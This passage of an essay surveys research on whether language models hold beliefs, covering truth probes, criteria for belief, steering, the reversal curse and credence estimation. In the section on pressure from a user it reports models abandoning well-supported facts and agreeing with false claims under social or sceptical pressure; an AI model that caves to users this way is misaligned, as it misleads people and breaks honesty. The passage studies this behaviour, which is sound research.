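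Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The penalty was very low, but accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest score this method can get. The probes had mostly learned which sentence of each pair contained the negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. A probe that gave every positive sentence 0.97 and every negated one 0.03 would have a penalty of 0.0009. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to remove signs of the negation, but the adjustment didn't work on these sentences, which were simpler than the film reviews and other long texts in the original study.

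### What travels with truth

More negations in the training data would probably produce better probes. Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general worry, which they illustrate with an image classifier. If every cow in its training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise grass, and then it will mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

Truth correlates with many other properties in the sentences researchers use to test probes. They can only use sentences whose labels are beyond dispute, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true sentences left are nearly all widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe that detected only whether most people believe a sentence would pass the test. Including popular misconceptions would help to distinguish truth from common belief, but not from what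 textbooks assert.

A record of what people commonly believe helps a model predict text, whether or not the model takes any of it to be true. A probe that found only this record would therefore not count against the competence argument. Training the probe without labels doesn't solve this problem, because one consistent person's opinions are as coherent as the truth.

Later results are mixed. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared many ways of building probes for Llama-2-13b-chat. On datasets they weren't trained on, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained on that dataset, and the best reached 92%. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some studies find directions for truth that carry over to many subjects and even to strategic deception, while others find several distinct notions of truth in the same model.

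A finding by Bürger and colleagues, described in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), could explain part of the disagreement. They found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is positive or negative. A probe trained only on positive sentences could easily pick up a mixture of the two and then fail on sentences containing "not".

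A probe for truth may also respond partly to whether a statement's subject appeared in the model's training text, rather than to whether the statement is true. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* examined how adding statements that were neither true nor false moved a probe's boundary for truth. Claims about invented things that were presumably absent from the training text moved the boundary more than claims from well-known fiction did.

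### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for deciding when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" and most similar sentences correctly | It does no better than guessing about famous cities |
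| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Reversing the mark on "75 is bigger than 50" makes the model worse at comparing the numbers | A probe can read the state, but changing it makes no difference to the output |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and ignores mere changes of wording | "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same mark with its halves swapped | "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation both get the mark for "true" |
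| Uniformity | The same code marks truth on every subject | One direction marks truth for both cities and plants | The direction for truth about cities marks falsehood about plants |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why a model does so well. This requirement applies only to suitable questions, just as someone trying to interpret a stranger's language would start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave the stranger's opinions on monetary policy until later. Once researchers have a reliable way to find a model's true beliefs, they can look for its false ones.

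In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann explain why a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief, with the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips, but these forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle still buys shares according to his own bad judgement. A probe could similarly extract accurate numbers from activations that the model uses for something else. So a probe's output of 0.8 needn't be the model's credence, since training penalised the probe, not the model, for inaccurate numbers.

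A coherence test can rule out some properties that correlate with truth, such as being widely believed. Presumably hardly anyone has an opinion on whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. A state that represented "most people believe this" would therefore assign a low value both to the claim that the number is even and to the claim that it is odd, whereas coherent credences in the two would add up to 1. But the test couldn't rule out a state that represented what one consistent author thinks.

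The uniformity criterion is there partly to help researchers. If a model represented truth differently for every subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it tracked truth piecemeal, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on statements about cities to find out what it believed about medicine. Failing the uniformity criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use criterion.

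The four criteria also don't cover reference. Someone who accepts the grounding argument could agree that a state meets all four and still deny that it is about Paris.

### Testing the criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to a range of models. They used linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations and so can do little to work out an answer themselves. Some probes read the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates and passes on. Others read individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

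Large models did well on accuracy. The researchers tested use by steering the models, or pushing their activations along the direction a probe had found, and this reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

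Moderate coherence could mean that the models are somewhat inconsistent, as people are, which would be compatible with belief. It could also mean that the probes aimed slightly off the right direction, or that they detected something that tracks truth in simple sentences but not in complicated ones. Only the last explanation supports the sceptic, but an overall score doesn't show which is right. The particular sentences on which a state fails would be better evidence. Failures on long, tangled sentences would resemble human confusion, while failures whenever a sentence contains "not" would resemble those of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes.

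If pushing a model's activations along a direction makes it write "false" when someone asks whether Paris is the capital of France, the direction may control only the choice between the words "true" and "false". The steering would be better evidence of a belief if the model also named a different city when asked where to send a diplomat to France.

### Rival answers inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when two answers compete. They were testing for one item on a list of possible indicators of consciousness. To have this indicator, a system must form beliefs, choose actions based on them and update them by monitoring itself. They stress that having it wouldn't prove that a model is conscious.

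A typical prompt stated that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it. The true answer is Nissan, and the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading claim. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer. To see which company was prominent at a given step, the researchers copied the model's activations into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Nissan, that step scored a point for Nissan. They averaged the points over many steps and layers and then took the difference:

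dominance = score for the true answer − score for the false answer

Positive numbers favour the true answer. The table gives the median for factual questions in two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
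| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The false answer gained more from being asserted in the prompt than from being merely mentioned there, so repetition of a word doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers also strengthened the losing answer by adding its activations while the model was reasoning. On factual questions, this shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 67–85% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Those figures include any cases where the model still gave the same answer.

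The researchers also tested whether models could report these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, a model rated the strength of an answer in its own activations as low, medium or high. On factual questions the models were right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers added to Gemma's activations those for the false answer, without changing the text, the share of "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. On a harder task about pronouns, Llama's ratings were hardly better than guesses.

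These results show that a model's internal states can shape its answer and that the model has some access to those states. They are weaker evidence of belief, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treat any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the prompt as a belief. A model can represent Fiat without representing it as the maker of the car, and it might also represent Fiat if it were only supposing that the claim was true.

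The instructions in the table make this a serious concern. Telling Gemma to defer to the user instead of trusting its own knowledge moved the median by 0.48, while replacing Reddit with an encyclopedia moved it by 0.18. In Llama the shifts were 0.14 and 0.07. Unlike the name of a source, an instruction to defer to the user isn't evidence about who made the car. A state that responds more to instructions than to evidence behaves more like going along with a claim than believing it, although the instructions may have been a stronger intervention than the change of source.

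### Three things called belief

Studies of language models also use "belief" in two other senses, and it is easy to mistake results about one sense for results about another. In the first, a model represents what somebody else believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models the text "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's actual color.

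Steele and colleagues traced this to two separable mechanisms, a slot that holds a colour and a router that selects which colour to read. The slot works the same way for Anna's colour and the real one. When they moved the part of the activations that carried one into the place of the other, the answer moved 87–95% of the way, according to their summary of results for three models. The router was much more specific to the kind of question, with at most 16% carrying over.

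*One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that this arrangement also separates reality from paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations.

Other studies have found more of the mechanisms that models use to track characters' beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes on certain attention heads could read a character's belief status with more than 80% accuracy, while most heads were of little use. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* used stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model links each character, object and state, then retrieves the combination when a question requires it. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that such representations are structured, but that changes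 to the prompt easily disrupt them.

A novelist can keep track of what Anna thinks about a cup without believing anything about the cup herself, since there is no cup. The model's "red" may likewise record only how things stand in the text. The results are still some evidence of belief, because a believer has to treat "the cup is blue" differently from "Anna believes the cup is blue", and these models have a mechanism for doing so. If a model couldn't keep track of other people's beliefs, that wouldn't show that it had none of its own. A toddler who can't yet work out that her father is mistaken about something still has plenty of beliefs.

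Levinstein and Herrmann worried that a truth probe might detect "person X believes this" instead of "this is true". This research makes that worry more pressing, because models do represent what particular people believe.

In the remaining sense, a "belief state" is a running probability distribution over hidden variables. Imagine a machine with a hidden switch that prints a letter every second. When the switch is on, the machine prints "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise. When it is off, it prints "a" only 20% of the time. Before each new letter after the first, the switch has a 10% chance of flipping. An observer who starts with no idea about the switch and sees an "a" should calculate

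P(on) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Allowing for a possible flip lowers this to 0.74, and a second "a" raises it to about 0.92. The observer's belief state at any moment is the pair of probabilities for "on" and "off".

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models very long sequences from machines of this general kind, called hidden Markov models. Once a model had read at least 15,000 symbols, linear probes trained on its activations at 1,000 positions in a sequence could recover the belief state at 4,000 others.

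A model that predicts the next symbol well might seem to have a belief state when it has only that prediction. In the switch example, the two can't be told apart because the probability of "on" determines the probability of the next "a", and vice versa. The researchers therefore compared their probes with controls, including one for next-symbol probabilities. In Mess3, one of their machines, the next-symbol probabilities also determine the belief state, and the activations correctly showed nothing beyond the prediction. The comparison is informative only for machines whose hidden states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

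Belief states, like credences, are coherent numbers between 0 and 1. But these belief states concern the source of a string of symbols, and an ideal predictor needs them whether or not it takes any sentence to be true. Finding them is therefore compatible with the competence argument, though it undermines the cruder view that a language model just strings together sequences it has seen before. A model that can track a hidden switch could in principle track which city is France's capital as a hidden cause of what people write. We would need an experiment about France to show that it does so, and another to show that it relies on the result as true.

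### Reading a network's attitudes

David Chalmers has proposed that researchers interpret networks by the propositional attitudes they hold, which he calls "propositional interpretability". A mechanical explanation of why a model answers "Paris" might be that certain units respond to questions about France and raise the score of that token. A propositional explanation would be that the model believes Paris is the capital of France and wants to answer the user's question. An engineer could use the mechanical explanation to find which parts to adjust, while the propositional explanation would also help predict how the model will answer a question about embassies.

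According to Friedman and Duede, people usually try to carry out such a project by listing the standard features of belief, of desire and of intention, and then searching the network for a state that has the features on one list and not the others. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria serve as the list for belief.

They object that this method is too narrow to rule out other explanations. One is "acceptance", a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Suppose a woman believes that the road to the airport will be clear. If missing her flight would be a disaster, she may plan as though there will be a traffic jam. She accepts that there will be one, for the purposes of this trip, without believing it. If nothing depended on her arriving on time, she would plan for a clear road. What she accepts changes with the stakes, even when the evidence, and therefore her belief,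 stays the same.

A state of acceptance would influence what a model writes, occur across many topics and be fairly coherent, so it could do well on most of the four criteria. A probe trained on true and false sentences wouldn't distinguish acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede say that to tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see which changes the state. The effect of instructions on Gemma and Llama suggests that mistaking acceptance for belief is more than a theoretical possibility.

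Researchers choose the concepts a probe looks for, and this choice can affect what they find. In work on a model trained on Othello games, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Likewise, a researcher probing for truth may find only a rough match if the model categorizes statements in some other way.

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers begin with behaviour, a point they borrow from neuroscientists who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists who studied weakly electric fish used to apply electrical signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals are mostly attempts at communication and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman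 and Duede think the natural setting for a language model is conversation, and they want researchers to vary the prompts, the tools and how much of the conversation the model can draw on.

A pattern of activations counts as a mark for "true" only because of what the model does with it, as Herrmann and Levinstein already concede by requiring that the model use it. But behaviour alone is also inconclusive because, according to the competence argument, skill with language explains all of it. Similarly, the biologists learned which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt, but they still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

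### A result that would count against the competence argument

To challenge the competence argument, researchers would need to find a case where what fits the text differs from what is true, and a state inside the model that matches the truth in that case.

They could ask a model to write a story in the voice of a man who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The fitting word in the story is "Sydney". Suppose a probe found a state that went on marking "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true while the model wrote "Sydney" again and again. This would still be only a reading, and the state might record what encyclopedias say. So the researchers would reverse the mark and nothing else, and then give the model two tasks:

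- **Carry on with the story.** The text should hardly change, because it depends on what the character thinks.
- **Plan an ambassador's first week in Australia, without a word about capitals in the prompt.** The itinerary should move from Canberra to Sydney.

The mark should also change when the model reads good evidence that parliament has moved, but not when the prompt only raises the stakes or tells the model to pretend. If all this happened for many facts, the best explanation of the itinerary would be that the model relied on a proposition it took to be true. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering experiments provide part of this evidence by identifying a state that affects behaviour. Steele and colleagues provide another part by showing that models can keep a character's view separate from the facts as the text gives them.

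If a sceptic counts the state as part of the model's linguistic competence, then "competence" includes taking propositions to be true and relying on them. Explaining an answer by competence would then no longer be an alternative to explaining it by belief.

Failure to find such a state would be less conclusive, because knowledge of Australia's capital might be spread through the network in a form that no current probe can read. This wouldn't trouble a dispositionalist, who thinks a believer needs no internal mark for "true" as long as it behaves accordingly, for example by placing the ambassador to Australia in Canberra.

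## Telling belief from linguistic competence in behaviour

A dispositionalist can use a model's behaviour, without a probe, to find out whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One correct answer isn't enough, since a doll with the right recording could give it. A person's belief shows up in many different situations. A woman who believes that Canberra is the capital will say so when asked for the capital in a quiz. She will also think of it when her son asks what Canberra is known for, when a colleague insists that the capital is Sydney, and when she addresses a letter to the Australian prime minister. Someone who has only memorised the answer to the quiz question won't be able to use it in these other situations.

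Researchers can vary the prompt and check whether a model's answers stay consistent. Consistency doesn't by itself refute the argument that the model has only linguistic competence, because consistent text is usually also text that fits the context. Inconsistency is more informative. If a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another, no single belief about the capital explains both answers.

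### Rewording, implication and translation

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, ran early tests of this kind on small models with about 100 million parameters. They first trained the models further to answer questions or to label statements as true or false. On one set of paired questions, such as which team a player called Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with, the models gave the same answer to both wordings 69.5% of the time. On a second set, which used stilted phrases such as "has relation 'award received' to", they did so only 25.8% of the time.

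The models were more consistent when they were right. On the first set, their answers to the two wordings matched 91.8% of the time when the original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong. That would make sense if the models had something like beliefs about some of the facts and guessed the rest. A person with no idea which team an athlete plays for may also guess differently when asked again.

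Hase and colleagues also tested whether models respect implications, such as that a viper has a brain if it is a vertebrate. When models correctly labelled the first statement in such a pair, they gave the right label to the implied statement 85.6% of the time. They could have inferred the second fact from the first or learned the two separately. The reverse test is harder to pass by learning facts separately. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time.

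In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's weights to reverse its answer to one statement, then checked which other answers changed. They could see no reason why these answers were connected. In a collection of 10,444 statements, 5% of these changes turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones. Persuading a person that vipers are invertebrates wouldn't change her views on Chile. But altering weights is more like surgery than persuasion, and surgery can damage beliefs that a person really has.

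Some current models are about ten thousand times as large, and they do better. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a later study in which Moore and colleagues reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. Modern models were fairly consistent on simple factual topics and less consistent on controversial ones. People's answers to survey questions on controversial topics also change with the wording. Kripke's Pierre was not consistent across languages, since he praised London in French and complained about it in English. A model that gives the same answer in both languages has connected "Londres" and "London", which Pierre had not done.

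### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who believes that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often learn to answer only one of these kinds of question. They trained GPT-3 models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time and the name 0.0% of the time.

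When a model had learned facts with the name first and was then given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. This was worse than ordinary forgetting, because a person who can't quite recall a name will usually recognise it when she hears it.

The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son, presumably because most texts about the two begin with him. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in how training stores facts in the weights.

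A valid reversal test has to use the inverse relation, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France should be able to say which country has Paris as its capital. Swapping the two ends of a sentence isn't always a fair test, because "Paris is a city" doesn't imply "A city is Paris".

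Recent work has improved models' answers to reversed questions, but it hasn't shown that models store such facts as people do. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that small models still scored close to 0% on reversed questions after ordinary training on the next word. When models were trained to fill in words hidden elsewhere in the sentence, the score on invented celebrities rose to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. But the score stayed at 0% if the training never made a model fill in the item that the reversed question asked for. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a one-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing the sentences it trained on.

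Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined activations in the models that had succeeded. If training had produced one representation of the fact, the activations for the two directions should have been close together. They were far apart, and a simple probe couldn't find a distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored the two directions separately, but couldn't rule out a more complicated connection between them.

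A model that contained something equivalent to capital(Paris, France) could use it to name the capital given the country, or the country given the capital. Separate entries for the two directions look more like two associations. Testing a model in both directions won't distinguish these cases for Paris and France, because texts state the fact both ways so often that the model will pass in either case. For a fact that appears in only a few texts, failing the test is good evidence that the model hasn't learned the relation between the two things.

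People also learn some things in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and a student who practises vocabulary only from French into English will struggle to translate into French. Yet someone who reads that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can normally say who composed it. Human memory for plain facts seems to depend much less on word order, although Berglund and colleagues mostly left the question of whether people show a reversal curse to later research.

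### Pressure from a user

People usually keep a well-supported belief when someone merely insists that it is false. Sokol and colleagues tested whether models do the same with five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, the user asserted the opposite of one claim, and the model at first disagreed. The user then tried 20 kinds of pressure, one per turn, without offering evidence against the claim itself. For example, the user appealed to friendship or trust, argued that a model can't really know anything because its convictions are only statistics from its training text, or used the model's earlier concessions against it.

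The researchers tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, running each conversation five times. Every model gave in at some point. In the first group this typically took three to eight turns, and some models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted that Barcelona is Spain's capital after an appeal to trust between friends. Some of the newer models resisted such appeals but gave in to arguments about knowledge. They first conceded that their confidence was only statistical weight, then applied this concession to particular facts and withdrew the claim.

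Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs, meaning beliefs so central that a person keeps them even when she can't answer an objection. The models maintained the claims while they could offer rebuttals and gave them up when they no longer could. A person can give up an ordinary belief in the same way, so the conclusion leaves open whether the models had any beliefs about Madrid.

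The standard was also strict. A model counted as giving way at a turn if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement in even one of the five runs. Many people would fail a test like this. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About three quarters of the participants went along with the actors at least once, although they could see the lines.

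People can also accept a sceptical argument against something and keep relying on it. David Hume wrote that his doubts about everything faded once he dined and played backgammon with his friends. The experiment records what models say about a claim, so it would be useful to ask a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat to plan a flight from Chile to Australia. In one conversation, GPT-4o went on to describe horizons and the movement of the sun as they might be on a flat Earth. Sokol and colleagues see this as a sign that the change had spread to related claims, as a change in belief would, but someone improvising a story would do the same. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that a model could still have been pretending without saying so.

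They didn't put people through the same conversations, but they predict that people would more often keep the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. No model did this at the point where it gave in. If the prediction holds, this difference would distinguish people from models more clearly than the fact that models can give in.

A believer should also respond to good evidence, so stubbornness is not enough for belief. Sokol and colleagues mention an earlier test of belief revision by Wilie and colleagues, in which even large models performed close to chance. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and at other times failed to change them when the evidence supported it.

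### One number behind many answers

The tests so far compare a few answers at a time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single hidden number can account for a whole range of answers and decisions. If a model acts as though it had a credence, an observer should be able to estimate that credence from some of its outputs and predict the rest. Their procedure has four steps:

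1. Describe a case in which some yes-or-no fact is unknown, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
2. Give the model 16 separate prompts about the case. Three ask how likely the fact is, and 13 ask for a decision that depends on it.
3. Use some of the responses to estimate a hidden number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means stronger belief.
4. Predict the remaining responses from that number alone, and compare the predictions with what the model did.

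Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas. The first set concerned real patients from an American health survey. The second came from games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. The third described social science experiments, and the model had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. The nine models ranged from a small version of Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

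For highly capable models, the hidden number predicted behaviour well. Given two cases with different outcomes, the predictions ranked them correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the models' responses. The figures were much lower for less capable models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference, which suggests that one was enough for these decisions.

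In a harder test, the researchers used some kinds of prompt to estimate the general relation between the hidden number and decisions, then applied it to another kind of prompt or to a different area. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. This is useful evidence because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, whereas predicting how a model will bet on kidney disease from how it handles Werewolf is much harder.

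### From one bet to the next decision

Suppose a model reads about a 70-year-old man who has neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. It may accept or decline a bet that wins r points if he has chronic kidney disease and loses one point if he doesn't. If the model's credence that he has the disease is c, accepting the bet will gain it on average

r × c − (1 − c) = (r + 1) × c − 1

points. This is more than zero when c is greater than 1/(r + 1). A model that only wants points should therefore accept if its credence is above that threshold. The bets in the study had these thresholds:

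| Points won if he has the disease | Points lost if he doesn't | Credence above which the bet is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

Suppose the model accepts the bet that wins four points. An observer can infer that its credence is at least 0.2 and predict that it will also accept the bet that wins nine. The observer can also predict a decision that involves no betting. If the user says that missing a case of the disease is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient, the model should recommend screening, because the threshold is 0.1, the same as for the nine-point bet. If the model then declines the bet that wins two points, its credence should be between 0.2 and 0.33, and it should give a number in that range when asked directly how likely the disease is.

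Real responses are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder allow for some randomness. Their formula for the probability of accepting is

logit P(accept) = α + β × logit(c), with β greater than 0

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the researchers estimate α and β from the model's behaviour. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the model accepts half the time when its credence is 0.2, about 75% of the time at 0.3 and about 16% at 0.1. The larger β is, the more closely the model follows a strict threshold. The most capable models in the study came close to following one.

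Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't framed as a bet. For example, a model might give the disease a probability of 0.6 but decline a bet that wins two points or loses one, although accepting would gain 0.8 points on average. This could be a contradiction, or the model could be averse to risk, as many people are. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest models. In the best of them, the stated probability predicted the model's other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining evidence together.

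Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, but not necessarily early ones. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they suggest that these weaker models may also have degrees of belief but convert them poorly into numbers and decisions. Similarly, a person may be fairly sure that it will rain without being able to say whether she is 70% or 80% sure, or what odds she would accept.

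Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They studied only isolated decisions about a single yes-or-no fact. The model also receives the patient's details and writes out its reasoning for every prompt, so it may work out the risk afresh each time. If so, it could still have a belief while it answers, but the results would provide little evidence of lasting beliefs stored in the weights, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

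But the results make the competence argument harder to defend, because an estimate of a patient's risk that guides bets, screening decisions and stated probabilities does much of what a credence does.

### Credence as readiness to say yes

Hofweber and colleagues' Minimal Assent Connection defines a credence without any bets or decisions. They start from how likely the model is to answer "yes" to a direct question about a proposition p:

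P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

This turns a probability of a token into a number for a proposition, but it comes out too low in two ways. The model may agree with "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", or it may avoid the question by saying that an AI model can't comment. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives as(p), and of all the ways of disagreeing, which gives ds(p). They define the credence as

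cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.54 to replies that agree that Paris is the capital of France, 0.06 to replies that disagree and 0.40 to everything else. Its credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. This calculation leaves out the 0.40, so evasive replies no longer count as doubt. The researchers think that comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice.

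Some researchers leave replies such as "I am quite sure" out of their definition of credence because these also describe the model's confidence. A model that says it is certain should have a high credence, and researchers can check whether it does only if the definition doesn't already count such statements.

The definition allows incoherent credences. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked could have a credence of 0.7 that Paris is the capital of France and 0.7 that it isn't, which add up to 1.4. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they want to ask whether models meet the norm that the two should add up to 1. But these numbers may then measure the model's tendency to agree more than its beliefs. If a user has just persuaded a model to say that the Earth is flat, the definition would probably give it a high credence in a flat Earth, whether it had changed its mind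 or was humouring the user.

Smolin and Wilder's approach deals with this better, because it treats each answer as an imperfect sign of the credence and checks it against decisions. The definition is also hard to apply in practice to models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of "yes" as the next token is a poor guide to such a model's eventual answer, so researchers would have to let it finish its reasoning many times and count how often it answers "yes". And the definition presupposes that the model has beliefs whose strength can be measured. On Hofweber and colleagues' own view, a base model generally has no beliefs, but the formula would still produce a number for it.

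### Many authors in one network

All these tests assume that the answers come from a single believer. If a model plays an astronomer in one answer and a flat-earther in another, the contradiction may be no more evidence of inconsistent beliefs than a disagreement between two people would be.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained to predict text learns to represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who might have written it. In his example, when the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that she expected the ball to land first, and added that she was wrong.

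Andreas demonstrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of simple propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten propositions from a single author, whose type isn't stated. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write its own. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O.

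The network had thus learned to write each article consistently as one type of author. A probe on its activations at the fifth proposition identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average state for articles of type A, 89% of what it wrote was of type A. So the state that tracked the author's view also influenced the text.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent, because its articles contradict one another. He also sees no reason to expect a real language model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition if the people who wrote its training text disagree, and he attributes beliefs only to the agents the model represents in a particular context. This goes too far for propositions on which almost all writers agree. Flat-earthers and astronomers both write that Paris is the capital of France, so even a base model could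 rely on that proposition across nearly all its characters. Later training also gives a chat assistant one main character, which Andreas's network didn't have.

### The model, the conversation and the character

The belief behind an assistant's answer about Canberra could belong to the trained network, one running conversation or the character. Smolin and Wilder take these three candidates from work by David Chalmers and others on what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. They call the network together with the text of one conversation an "instance".

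If each instance of a model is a separate believer, answering "Canberra" in one conversation and "Sydney" in another is not a contradiction. But tests within a single conversation still apply, because if a model gives in to a user after six turns, the same instance has changed its answer.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the instance, using DeepSeek V3.2 and a medium-sized version of Gemma 3. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Instances therefore come to differ as they reason, even when they start from the same description.

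Instances of the same model also have much in common. An observer who estimated the hidden number from one instance could usually predict something about how another would respond to the same case, though less well than from that other instance's own earlier responses. This suggests attributing lasting, widely shared knowledge to the model and a judgement about a particular patient to the instance. A doctor may also reach different conclusions about the same patient on two mornings, but she is less divided than the model because she can remember the first conclusion on the second morning. One instance has no access to what another has written unless other software passes it on.

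### Machines, roles and minimal agents

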